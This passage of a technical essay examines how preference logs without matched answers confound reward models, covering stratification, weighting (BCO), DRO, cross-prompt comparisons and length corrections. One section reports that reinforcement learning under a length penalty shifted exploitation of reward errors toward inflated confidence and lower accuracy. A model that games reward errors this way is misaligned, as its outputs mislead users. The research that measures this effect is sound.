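In one set of experiments that does link labels to prompts, unmatched data did better than the theory suggests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, asked whether annotators should compare answers to the same prompt. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either between two answers to one prompt or between two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset. They used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers to each new prompt. Training on comparisons across prompts led to better picks for six language models and on two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.

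Instead of using people for these comparisons, Sun and colleagues simulated the annotator with an existing reward model, which they call the golden reward model. If two answers had golden scores that differed by $\Delta r$, the simulated annotator preferred the higher-scoring one with probability $\sigma(\beta|\Delta r|)$, with $\beta=1$ in the main experiment. It therefore nearly always preferred the higher-scoring answer when the difference was large, but was close to guessing when the difference was small. Sun and colleagues also used the golden scores to measure how good the chosen answers were.

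Much of the advantage of comparing answers across prompts comes from more accurate labels. Answers to different prompts usually differ more in golden score, so the annotator makes fewer mistakes. Sun and colleagues prove this for a broad class of score distributions. If the scores within each prompt follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, about 67.5% of same-prompt labels are correct. If the prompts' averages also follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, the variance doubles for comparisons across prompts and 72.5% of the labels are correct. But half of the variance in the gaps then comes from differences between prompts, so many of the additional correct labels reflect only which prompt had the better answers.

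To find out when comparisons across prompts help most, Sun and colleagues had the golden model score ten answers to each prompt. When the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked answers, they often produced reward models that could barely improve on the language model's ordinary answers, and comparisons across prompts did much better. The advantage of crossing prompts shrank when the pairs consisted of the best and worst answers. Randomly chosen pairs of answers to the same prompt had score gaps almost as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs.

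The pairs from the middle are a case of overmatching, like the siblings with similar diets. Shen and colleagues express the same point through Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's weights. For a linear reward it is

$$\sum_i (\phi_{i1}-\phi_{i2})(\phi_{i1}-\phi_{i2})^\top p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $\phi_{i1}$ and $\phi_{i2}$ are the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the chance that the first one wins. A feature that hardly differs between the answers adds almost nothing. A comparison with an obvious winner adds little either, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is then close to zero. When Shen and colleagues selected comparisons by criteria of this kind, allowing comparisons across prompts made the labelling more efficient.

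Besides Bradley-Terry models, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers that treated every answer separately and predicted whether it had won or lost its comparison. These classifiers are the part of their experiments most relevant to unmatched logs. When comparisons cross prompts, an answer wins more often if its prompt has high golden scores in general, so the share of good labels depends on the prompt, as it does in a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Classifiers trained on these comparisons still picked better answers than classifiers trained on same-prompt comparisons. A link between prompts and labels thus doesn't have to ruin the ranking, and the harm it does can be smaller than the gain from more varied and less noisy comparisons.

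The result may not carry over to human ratings. The golden model scored all answers on one scale, and the theory assumes that every prompt-answer pair has a fixed value on such a scale. People choosing between a good birthday poem and a mediocre tax explanation may not have a consistent preference. Users who rate a single reply can also be stricter about some topics for reasons unrelated to the reply, whereas the simulated annotator's mistakes depended only on the gap between the golden scores. Confounding can also occur in the experiment only if features such as greater length were more common on prompts with high golden scores.

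### Pairing answers to similar prompts

If a log has no two answers to the same prompt, a developer can still match answers to similar prompts. In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this while training a language model. They compare every good answer in a batch with every bad one and give more weight to pairs whose prompts are similar. In their example, "Explain the concept of photosynthesis" is close to "Describe the importance of sunlight in plant growth", so a bad answer to the second prompt also serves as a bad example for the first.

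A separate small network turns each prompt into an embedding. If the embeddings of good answer $i$'s prompt and bad answer $j$'s prompt are a distance $d_{ij}$ apart, the weight of the comparison is

$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\omega_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij})$, averaged over all comparisons, where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards. A small weight makes the term almost constant, so training largely ignores the comparison.

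The weights for each good answer add up to one, even if the batch contains no similar prompt. With $\tau=0.1$ and three bad answers at distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the nearest one gets 67% of the weight, the same as if the distances were 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Epidemiologists normally set a maximum distance and leave people without a close match unmatched.

Another difficulty is the prompt-only term of the implicit reward, $\beta\log Z(x)$, which no longer cancels when the prompts differ. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that similar prompts have similar values of $Z(x)$, so the weighting makes it reasonable to ignore the difference. They report better results than DPO and KTO on dialogue and summarization, so the method can be useful. But a gain in overall quality doesn't measure how much of the prompt's influence remains.

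How much confounding remains after matching depends on whether similar prompts are also equally difficult. Suppose two prompts have nearly identical embeddings and are equally common in the log, but 80% of the answers to one are good and only 40% of the answers to the other. If good and bad answers are paired at random within this group, half of the pairs contain a good answer to the easier prompt and a bad answer to the harder one. One pair in twelve contains the reverse, and the rest compare two answers to the same prompt. In the mixed pairs, the easier prompt therefore supplies the good answer six times as often as the harder one, so the reward model gives undeserved credit to any feature associated with easier prompts.

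Mansournia and colleagues describe the same problem in studies that match on broad age groups. The risk of some cancers changes so much within five years that people in the same group still aren't comparable. In the steps example, showing steps would still look harmful after matching on a classifier that is right about difficulty 90% of the time. Embeddings may be much less accurate. The embeddings Hasanaliyev and colleagues used predicted average scores much better across categories than within mathematics, which suggests they capture topic better than difficulty.

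Closer matching reduces this error but discards more data. Even with two levels of difficulty, pairing the logged answers in the steps example leaves out 984 of the 2,000, 640 of them good answers to easy prompts and 344 bad answers to hard ones. Of the 508 pairs that remain, about 104 have steps only in the good answer and about 46 only in the bad one. The ratio of these counts gives the correct 2.25, but it uses only 300 of the original answers. Weighting can use more of the log than one-to-one pairing, but it can't supply good answers for a kind of prompt that has none.

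### Writing the missing answer

A developer can have a language model write the matching example instead of searching a log for one. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes this procedure for a medical assistant, where users' likes and dislikes rarely come with several answers to the same question. One model identifies what was good or bad about the logged answer. Another then rewrites the answer, making a liked answer worse or correcting the weaknesses of a disliked one. The developers also generate answers with different model versions and degrees of randomness, and an automated judge checks all the pairs. Pairs based on real user feedback were 92% accurate, compared with 83% for purely synthetic pairs.

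Both answers share a prompt, so the prompt's offset cancels. But the procedure assumes the user was reacting to the quality of the answer. If someone disliked a correct reply because it contained bad news, the "corrected" version may be worse. The automated check can catch such cases only if the judge recognises them.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of the written answer also matters a great deal for models that score descriptions of images, where the image is part of the prompt. Li and colleagues used captions from the web as good answers and produced the bad ones automatically. One method attached the caption of a different image. Another changed a fact in the original caption, such as "red" to "blue" in "two brown horses beside a red fence".

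A simplified model in the paper shows what each method teaches. Suppose a caption has a topic $t$ and is either correct or incorrect, and that a fraction $\eta$ of captions is correct whatever the image or topic. Let $p_x(t)$ be the probability of the topic for image $x$, and $p(t)$ its probability over all images. If the bad examples are captions of other images, the ideal score of a correct caption is

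$$\log\frac{p_x(t)\,\eta}{p(t)\,\eta}+\phi(x)=\log\frac{p_x(t)}{p(t)}+\phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is an offset for the image. An incorrect caption has $1-\eta$ in both places instead of $\eta$, which also cancels. The score therefore measures whether the topic suits the image, and a true and a false caption about the same horses score the same. If the bad example is an edited copy that switches a caption between correct and incorrect, the topic cancels instead. The correct version then scores higher by $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. With 90% of the original captions correct, this is 2.2, so the method tolerates some errors in the originals.

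In experiments, matched bad examples worked better than unmatched ones. A model whose only bad examples were captions of other images separated its training pairs with 99% accuracy, but scored 55.9% on a benchmark of human preferences, slightly below the 56.3% it scored without any training. The same model reached 58.2% when the bad examples were altered versions of the original captions. For generated images, bad examples from other prompts gave no benefit (52.7%, against a baseline of 53.2%), while images with one planted error gave 56.0%.

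A bad answer in an unmatched log responds to its own prompt, whereas these captions, taken from other images, usually have nothing to do with the image beside them. In both cases, training rewards whatever feature most easily separates good from bad examples. In a log where poems get most of the thumbs-up and programs get most of the thumbs-down, that feature is again the topic.

Sharing a prompt doesn't prevent confounding if the good and bad answers differ in some other systematic way. Li and colleagues trained a version with human captions as the good examples and a language model's captions of the same images as the bad ones. It was right only 36% of the time on the benchmark, well below chance, because it had learned to recognise human writing. Rewriting answers to logged prompts carries a similar risk. If a procedure makes liked answers worse and disliked answers better, the rewrite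 is the bad example on prompts whose answers users mostly liked and the good example on prompts whose answers they mostly disliked. A reward model could then learn to prefer the original style on easy prompts and the rewriter's style on hard ones, so the prompt would still influence its scores.

Small edits avoid most differences in authorship, but training on them doesn't prepare a reward model for every choice it will have to make. The models trained on edits ranked an original caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But when they chose among 16 captions written by a language model, their choices contained about as many invented objects as the language model's default caption. Li and colleagues then trained on 3,462 pairs of the language model's own right and wrong answers to the same prompts, labelled by automatic checks. The share of captions with invented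 objects was 5.1 percentage points lower among the chosen captions than among the default ones. The language model's own mistakes were thus better training material than artificial ones, at least where a program could find them.

### Shortcuts in the answer alone

Matching controls only for what the two answers have in common, such as the prompt. If annotators tend to prefer long answers, or good answers happen to be longer, the answers in a pair will still tend to differ in length. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's cancels the prompt offset but doesn't change the weight the reward model gives to length.

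In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call such features artifacts. Their examples include bold text, bullet points and stock opening phrases. If 80% of the preferred answers in a dataset are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time just by choosing the longer answer. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary training on pairs can't always separate a preference for the artifact from a preference for the quality that comes with it. Their proof uses the extreme case in which artifact and quality are perfectly correlated. In real data, some short answers are better than long ones, so enough pairs can separate the two in principle, but a model can still gain accuracy from the shortcut when the correlation is weaker.

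Their remedy uses answers to other prompts, on top of the original matched pairs. For each prompt, they add the good and bad answers from two other randomly chosen examples, which makes six answers in total. Three rules label the 15 possible comparisons:

- The original pair keeps its label.
- An answer written for the prompt beats an answer written for another prompt (eight comparisons).
- Two answers written for other prompts tie (six comparisons).

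The ties matter most for handling artifacts such as answer length. If one irrelevant answer is long and the other short, the pair is still labeled a tie, so the reward model learns not to reward length. In comparisons between relevant and irrelevant answers, the dataset's good and bad answers appear equally often on both sides, so the artifact doesn't predict the winner.

Adding these comparisons raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A language model trained with the new reward model had a win rate of 52.49% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 33.46%. These win rates are corrected for length, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the improvement.

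This is compatible with the caption experiments, in which training on captions of other images made the reliance on length and style worse. Those models had only mismatched captions to learn from, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the comparisons between two relevant answers, which teach quality, and added ties, which penalise a preference for length.

Without such ties, a model can give length an arbitrary weight even when the edits are careful. Two-thirds of the edited captions that Li and colleagues used were exactly as long as the originals. But when they trained two models on the same data, the small model's scores fell with length (correlation −0.57) and the larger model's scores rose with it (0.44). In a safety category of the benchmark where length happens to predict the right answer, the small model was right 99.8% of the time and the larger one 18.7%. Most of the comparisons in their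 loss were between captions of different images, and Li and colleagues show that training on these comparisons can put a weight on length even if every edit preserves it.

The labels that Liu and colleagues add also have a weakness, because they always rank an answer written for another prompt below any answer written for the prompt at hand, even one that annotators rejected. This ranking is nearly always right for a recipe given in reply to a tax question, but it is less certain to be right for refusals and requests for clarification, which can suit many prompts equally well.

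## Can the prompt's effect be estimated and subtracted?

Matching by difficulty used only 1,016 of the 2,000 answers in the steps example. Stratification can use all of them. It sorts the examples into groups of similar prompts, called strata, compares answers only within each stratum, and combines the results into one figure. Epidemiologists often combine them with a formula that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959. Suppose stratum $i$ contains $n_i$ answers. Of those with the feature, $a_i$ are good and $b_i$ are bad, and of those without it, $c_i$ are good and $d_i$ are bad. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

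$$\frac{\sum_i a_i d_i/n_i}{\sum_i b_i c_i/n_i}.$$

In the steps example, easy prompts add 180 × 160 / 1,000 = 28.8 to the numerator and 20 × 640 / 1,000 = 12.8 to the denominator. Hard prompts add 46.08 to the numerator and 20.48 to the denominator. The ratio is 74.88 / 33.28 = 2.25, the correct value.

Pearce notes that the formula still works when individual strata are small, as long as there are enough people overall. If each stratum is a single matched pair, the formula reduces to the ratio of pair counts, which was 96 / 48 in his study. But a stratum with only good answers has $b_i=d_i=0$ and adds nothing to either sum. With many confounders, more strata are like this, and Pearce then prefers logistic regression.

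Regression adjustment puts the confounder into the formula for the label:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{good})=a+b\,d(x)+w\,f(x,y),$$

where $d(x)$ measures the prompt's difficulty and $f(x,y)$ is the feature of the answer. In the steps example, with $d=1$ for easy prompts, the fit gives $b=2.77$ and the correct $w=0.81$. Regression can handle several confounders at once and doesn't need to cut difficulty into levels, but it has to assume how the log-odds change with difficulty.

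Fitting the prompt baseline and the feature together avoids an error that arises when they are fitted in two stages. In the two-stage method, a model is trained to predict the label from the prompt alone and then frozen, and the feature is fitted to whatever is left. In the steps example, the prompt-only model would learn good-rates of 82% and 32.8%, which are 2.23 apart in log-odds. The correct gap is 2.77. The prompt-only gap is too small because answers to hard prompts show their steps more often, which raised their good-rate. A scorer that then added a constant and a weight for steps would give steps a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.81. The sign is right, but almost half of the effect has gone into the baseline.

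### Strata for text

A prompt's topic and difficulty are harder to adjust for than age, which is a number that people mostly report correctly and that doesn't depend on the exposure. A prompt's topic depends on who drew up the list of topics, and one prompt can belong to several. Its difficulty depends on which model is answering. Twenty topics and five levels of difficulty already make 100 strata, and in many of them nearly all the answers may have the same label.

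Coarser strata are safe in some cases. *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* (Kuo, Duan and Grady, 2018) simulated studies in which each sick person was matched to a healthy control within three years of their age. It compared an analysis that kept every matched set separate with an ordinary regression that ignored the sets and adjusted for age. When exposed people were on average 5 or 10 years older than unexposed people, both methods estimated the exposure's effect to within 5%. When the average gap was 20 years, the ordinary regression underestimated the effect by more than 5%. This suggests that a developer can merge similar prompts unless the feature is much more common on some kinds of prompt than on others. But the simulated risk changed with age exactly as the regression assumed, and nobody knows what curve a regression should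 assume for prompt difficulty.

Errors in the strata are probably a bigger problem than their width. The table gives the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio in the steps example for strata of different accuracy, assuming that the errors are unrelated to the steps and the label:

| Strata | Odds ratio for steps |
|---|---|
| None (the pooled log) | 0.41 |
| Topics that match the difficulty for 80% of prompts | 0.59 |
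| A difficulty classifier that is right 90% of the time | 0.87 |
| A classifier that is right 95% of the time | 1.22 |
| A classifier that is right 99% of the time | 1.91 |
| The true difficulty | 2.25 |

In this example, adjusting for topic when the confounder is really difficulty hardly helps.

### Measuring difficulty

Some common measures of difficulty can rank questions in the wrong order for language models. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and counted how many of ten language models answered each one correctly. They grouped the questions by this count and correlated the count with each group's average estimated difficulty. A good measure should have a correlation near −1. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates reading difficulty, had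 correlations between 0.19 and 0.64, so more models tended to get a question right when the formula rated it as harder. Asking a 70-billion-parameter model to rate the difficulty worked slightly better, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.43.

The paper's own method has a language model write up to 20 wrong answers to a question and rate how plausible each one is. It lowers the ratings of well-known candidates, using Wikipedia page views, and then computes the entropy of the ratings. A question counts as hard when the entropy is high, meaning that many wrong answers seem about equally plausible. The correlations were −0.88, −0.90 and −0.96 on three of the datasets and −0.62 on the fourth, which consists of science questions that require combining facts.

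These correlations are between group averages, so they don't show how often the method classifies a single question correctly. The table above suggests that this accuracy would have to be very high. The method also needs questions with short factual answers, because a request for something like a birthday poem has no clear wrong answers.

A developer could instead use the prompt's good-rate in the log, but this can leak the label. With one answer per prompt, the good-rate is either 0% or 100%. Stratifying by good-rate would then put all the good answers in one stratum and all the bad ones in another, leaving nothing to compare within either. Calculating the rate from only the prompt's other answers doesn't always prevent the leak. If the log consists of split pairs, with one good and one bad answer to each prompt, the label of one answer reveals the label of the other. A scorer given the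 other answer's label as an input could get every example right without reading any answers.

It is safer to generate new answers to the same prompts and have them labelled, or to predict the good-rate with a model trained on other prompts. A measure that depends on the text of the logged answer causes a different error. For example, longer answers often go with harder prompts, but showing the steps also makes an answer longer, so adjusting for length would remove part of the effect the developer wants to measure.

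### How many prompts share a baseline

Methods that train a language model directly on single labels also subtract a baseline. They differ in how many prompts share it.

Jung and colleagues shift every reward by the same amount. This brings the cross-entropy loss closer to the pair loss, but it leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

KTO estimates a new reference point for every batch. Batches normally mix prompts at random, so the estimate depends on which prompts are in the batch and isn't specific to any one of them. Even an exact reference point for each prompt would not solve the problem, because the reference point affects only how strongly KTO pushes an answer up or down, not which way.

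Subtracting a mean for each topic removes differences between topics, including any real differences in quality, but leaves differences in difficulty within each topic. This may be enough for a log like Meta's, which has large differences between uses of the chatbot. It would do little for a log made up only of mathematics problems.

The most fine-grained baseline is a separate value for every prompt. No log has enough answers for each prompt to measure these values directly, so a network has to learn to predict them from the prompt's text.

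### Direct Reward Optimisation

Richemond and colleagues do this in Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which trains a language model on single answers with numerical rewards. They rearrange the formula for the best model under the RLHF objective to get

$$r(x,y)=V(x)+\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\tau$ has the role that $\beta$ has in DPO. The value $V(x)$ is the prompt-only term that cancels in matched pairs, $\tau\log Z(x)$. DRO gives it a network of its own and trains both networks to make the two sides equal. The loss is

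$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Let $\delta$ be the expression inside the round brackets. Each training step computes $\delta$ for a batch of logged answers. It then changes the language model's parameters to raise the log-probability of answers with positive $\delta$ and lower it for those with negative $\delta$, in proportion to the size of $\delta$. The same step also updates the value network, raising $V(x)$ for positive $\delta$ and lowering it for negative $\delta$. If a prompt's answers all have high rewards, $V(x)$ rises until only the better-than-usual ones still have a positive $\delta$. Richemond and colleagues prove that the correct model and the correct values together minimise this loss. They are the only solution if the log covers every answer that the reference model could write.

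In the steps example, let a thumbs-up count as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, with $\tau=0.1$ and a reference model that shows its steps half the time. The ideal $V(x)$ is then 0.86 for easy prompts and 0.31 for hard ones. The trained model shows its steps 73% of the time on easy prompts and 83% on hard ones, so it moves in the right direction on both. The increase is larger on hard prompts because DRO uses the average reward, here the percentage of good labels, and showing steps raises that percentage more on hard prompts.

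Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Google's PaLM 2 judged which model gave the better answer:

| Comparison | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

Richemond and colleagues tried three values of $\tau$ for KTO and reported the best, but used a default of 1 for DRO, which favoured KTO. The training data favoured DRO, which used the numerical rewards. KTO needs good and bad labels, so they called an answer good if its reward was above the average of its batch. This discards information and makes the label depend on which other prompts were in the batch.

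The value for each prompt probably explains only part of DRO's lead over KTO. Even with a single value per batch and 10,000 training steps instead of the usual 40,000, DRO's small model beat the starting model more often than KTO's did. Using several values added 4.5 points to its win rate, and in a direct comparison the version with several values won 54.9% of the time. Using one network for both the values and the answers, instead of separate networks, lowered the win rate against the starting model by 21 points, to 55.5%.

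The models are small by current standards, and all the training data came from one dataset. Richemond and colleagues also didn't test a log in which good answers come mostly from easy prompts, the case where a learned value should help most.

### Removing the prompt from a score or a representation

Subtracting the prompt's level can also be tried on models trained with matched pairs. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noticed that their language models came to prefer certain formats whatever the user asked for. The researchers trace this to the prompt offset, which the pair loss does not constrain. If every answer to a request for a technical article is a technical article, a reward model may associate the offset for such requests with the format itself. A technical article written in reply to a request for an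 advertisement then gets the same bonus.

One prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The ordinary reward model gave a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15, so the article ranked higher. This is another way an offset that should cancel can end up in a feature's weight, even with matched data.

Their remedy adds a small output layer that reads only the prompt and predicts its average score, $C(x)$. The training loss gets the extra term

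$$\eta\big[(r(x,y^+)-C(x))^2+(r(x,y^-)-C(x))^2\big],$$

and reinforcement learning then uses $r(x,y)-C(x)$ as the reward. After this change, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76.

Subtracting $C(x)$ can't have caused the new order, because $C(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the extra loss term must have changed the reward model itself. If $C(x)$ is exactly the mean of the two scores, that term equals $\eta\,(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))^2/2$. It then pushes the model to narrow the gap between the good and bad answers' scores, without constraining their average.

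The results are mixed. Compared with ordinary RLHF, Wang and colleagues' method raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score from 29.5 to 31.6 on DROP, a reading test, and from 36.6 to 38.5 on TruthfulQA. It made almost no difference on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 31.7 to 31.0. The reward model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 74.0% on chat comparisons but rose by about 3 points on safety and on reasoning. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, subtracting the prompt's level alone lowered the average from 3.09 to 2.98, while a version that also corrects for length raised it to 3.67.

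Other researchers remove the prompt from a model's internal representation instead of from its score. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, do this for hallucination detectors. At each layer of a language model, they take the list of activations at the end of the question, $h_Q$, and at the end of the answer, $h_A$. They then subtract the part of the answer's activations that points in the same direction as the question's:

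$$v=h_A-\frac{h_A\cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q\rVert^2}\,h_Q.$$

A small classifier learns from $v$ whether the answer is wrong. In one version it also sees $h_Q$.

On data like that used in training, the version that kept the question ($h_Q$) had the highest AUROC in all 16 combinations of four language models and four datasets. But when detectors trained on general questions judged answers to biomedical ones, the version without $h_Q$ did better with all four models, scoring between 72% and 78%, compared with between 65% and 74% for the version with $h_Q$. An established detector that reads only the answer's activations scored between 55% and 64%. One would expect this if part of what a detector learns about questions holds only for the dataset it trained on.

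However, the question alone helps predict whether an answer is right. For two of the models, Yao and colleagues also tested detectors given only the question, which scored 71% and 73% on the biomedical data. Detectors given both sets of activations without subtraction scored 70% and 76%, while those using $v$ scored 77% and 78%, so the subtraction helped little for the second model. All of these scores are pooled, so they don't measure whether the subtraction made the detectors better at telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Other information about difficulty may also remain in $v$, since the formula removes only one direction per layer.

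### Too many baselines

If a shared baseline leaves confounding behind, the model can instead fit a separate baseline for each prompt during training. With cross-entropy and few answers per prompt, however, this creates a new error.

Take prompts with one good and one bad answer, and let the log-odds of a good label be $c(x)$ without a feature and $c(x)+w$ with it. If both answers have the feature, or neither does, the pair contains no information about $w$. If only the good answer has it, the probability of the two labels is

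$$\sigma(c+w)\,\big(1-\sigma(c)\big).$$

The maximum-likelihood value of $c$ is $-w/2$, which makes this probability $\sigma(w/2)^2$. If only the bad answer has the feature, the best $c$ is again $-w/2$, and the probability is $\sigma(-w/2)^2$.

With the 96 and 48 pairs from Pearce's matched study, the total log-likelihood is

$$2\times96\log\sigma(w/2)+2\times48\log\sigma(-w/2).$$

The likelihood is highest when $\sigma(w/2)=96/144$, so $w/2=\log 2$ and $w=\log 4$. The estimated odds ratio is therefore 4.00, while the correct one is 2.00. The estimated weight is double the correct one because each free baseline is fitted to only two labels.

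More pairs don't help, because each new pair brings a new baseline. Greene (2002), in *The Behavior of the Fixed Effects Estimator in Nonlinear Models*, cites proofs that the error in the log odds ratio stays at 100% for any number of pairs. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem. The error shrinks slowly as the groups get larger. In Greene's simulations of a closely related model with eight observations per group, estimates of a weight whose true value was 1 averaged about 1.2. He found that the usual standard errors were too small, so the inflated estimates look more certain than they are.

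Doubling every weight keeps the order of the answers to a prompt but changes the result of reinforcement learning, since doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the steps example with $\beta=1$, the best model shows its steps 69% of the time, but it would do so 84% of the time if the log odds ratios were doubled. A reward model doesn't have a free baseline for each prompt, but a large network that sees the same prompts many times could memorise something similar. It is unclear how close real networks come to this.

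The pair loss avoids the problem because it never estimates the baseline. Squared error avoids it too. As Greene explains, subtracting each group's mean in a linear model removes the group effects without distorting the weights. In DRO, if each prompt has two answers and its own freely fitted value, the best value is the average, over the two answers, of the part of the reward that the language model doesn't explain. Substituting this into the loss leaves only a comparison of the two answers. But with one answer per prompt, a freely fitted value can equal the reward, which makes the loss zero even if the language model hasn't changed. DRO therefore depends on the value network generalising from similar prompts rather than memorising each one.

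A common compromise treats the baselines as random draws from one distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Greene points out that this requires the baselines to be unrelated to the features. In a confounded log the two are related, so some of the confounding would remain.

### When removing one bias makes room for another

Even a correct estimate of one bias doesn't guarantee a better language model, because training can exploit the remaining errors in the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this with answer length in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty for every token from the reward model's score, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

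With the strongest length penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less reliable as a predictor of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation shifting from length to confidence, partly because a length penalty discourages hedging. The experiment can't rule out that some of the accuracy was lost directly because the model had less room to work out an answer.

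A correction can remove most of the pooled correlation between reward and answer length and still leave correlations within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction that fits a curve to the relation between reward and length across a whole dataset, then subtracts it. On the prompts of AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest models all ended up with negative correlations, and three of these were larger in size than before the correction. On GSM8K, all five models had positive within-prompt correlations afterwards. In one case, the accuracy of the answers chosen by best-of-n sampling on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points.

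A pooled curve mixes the effect of length with differences between the prompts that tend to get long or short answers. Subtracting it can therefore overcorrect when best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt. A developer who wants to correct for length, tone or any other feature of the answers should estimate its effect by comparing answers to the same prompt.

Subtracting an offset that depends only on the prompt leaves the best model under the RLHF objective unchanged, so in theory it can't move the optimisation to another bias. This doesn't hold for methods like the one from Wang and colleagues, which also change how the reward model scores different answers to the same prompt.

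Tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can give identical results on such a set, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome also depends on the language model that is trained against the reward. They recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-n sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough of this evidence reported to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

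## Can weighting make unmatched examples comparable?

Weighting keeps every logged answer but changes how much each one counts in training. Suppose most of the thumbs-up in a log are for poems and most of the thumbs-down are for programs. A developer can give more weight to the few bad poems and less to the many bad programs, until the weighted good and bad examples have the same mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues proposed this in the 2024 version of Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which trains a language model by applying binary cross-entropy to the model's implicit reward.

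### Binary Classifier Optimization

BCO relies on the fact that the cross-entropy loss on a good and a bad answer is an upper bound on their pair loss, the loss that DPO uses. Lowering this bound helps only if it is close to the pair loss and the two answers share a prompt. BCO has a correction for each condition.

The reward shift brings the ceiling closer. If the good answer has score $a$ and the bad one has score $b$, the gap between the ceiling and the pair loss comes from the terms $e^{-a}+e^{b}$ inside the logarithm. Subtracting a constant $\delta$ from both scores leaves the pair loss unchanged but turns these terms into

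$$e^{-(a-\delta)}+e^{\,b-\delta},$$

which is smallest at the midpoint, $\delta=(a+b)/2$. With scores of 2 and 1, the pair loss is 0.31 and the ceiling is 1.44. Subtracting 1.5 from both scores lowers the ceiling to 0.95. With single answers, BCO takes the midpoint of the good and bad examples' average rewards, updated as a moving average during training.

KTO's reference point has a similar role, but Jung and colleagues found that it fell to zero early in training. The average implicit reward tends to become negative as a model moves away from its reference model, and the code replaces negative averages with zero. With the reference point at zero, KTO behaves much like cross-entropy without a shift, except that its loss is bounded.

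The weights deal with the condition that the two answers share a prompt. The full loss in the 2024 version is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[-\log\sigma(r-\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\Big[\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x)}\,\big(-\log\sigma(\delta-r)\big)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the implicit reward of the logged answer. A bad answer to a prompt with a good-rate of 80% counts four times, and a bad answer to a prompt with a good-rate of 20% counts a quarter. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to $p(x\mid\text{good})/p(x\mid\text{bad})$, the density ratio between the prompts of the good examples and those of the bad ones. Multiplying the bad examples by it gives them the good examples' distribution of prompts. The weighted cross-entropy is then a ceiling on the pair loss for imaginary matched pairs, each made of a good and a bad answer to one prompt, even if the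 log contains no such pair.

The exact density ratio also includes the factor $P(\text{bad})/P(\text{good})$ for the whole log. Jung and colleagues leave it out by assuming equal numbers of good and bad examples. If the numbers are unequal, leaving it out only shifts every ideal score by the same constant.

When a prompt has only one answer, its good-rate is unknown, so BCO predicts it from similar prompts. A network with 137 million parameters turns each prompt into an embedding, and a logistic regression learns to predict the label from it. The accuracy of the weights depends entirely on these predictions.

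### What the weights remove

With correct weights, the prompt's good-rate disappears from the ideal score. Write $w(x)$ for the weight. For a given prompt and answer, the weighted odds of a good label are

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,\text{good})}{w(x)\,P(\text{bad}\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,\text{bad})}=\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{good})}{p(y\mid x,\text{bad})}.$$

The right side compares answers to one prompt and has no term for how often that prompt's answers are good. A model that can condition on the prompt and fits the weighted data perfectly will therefore learn to rank each prompt's answers correctly, and learning that frequency would not improve its fit.

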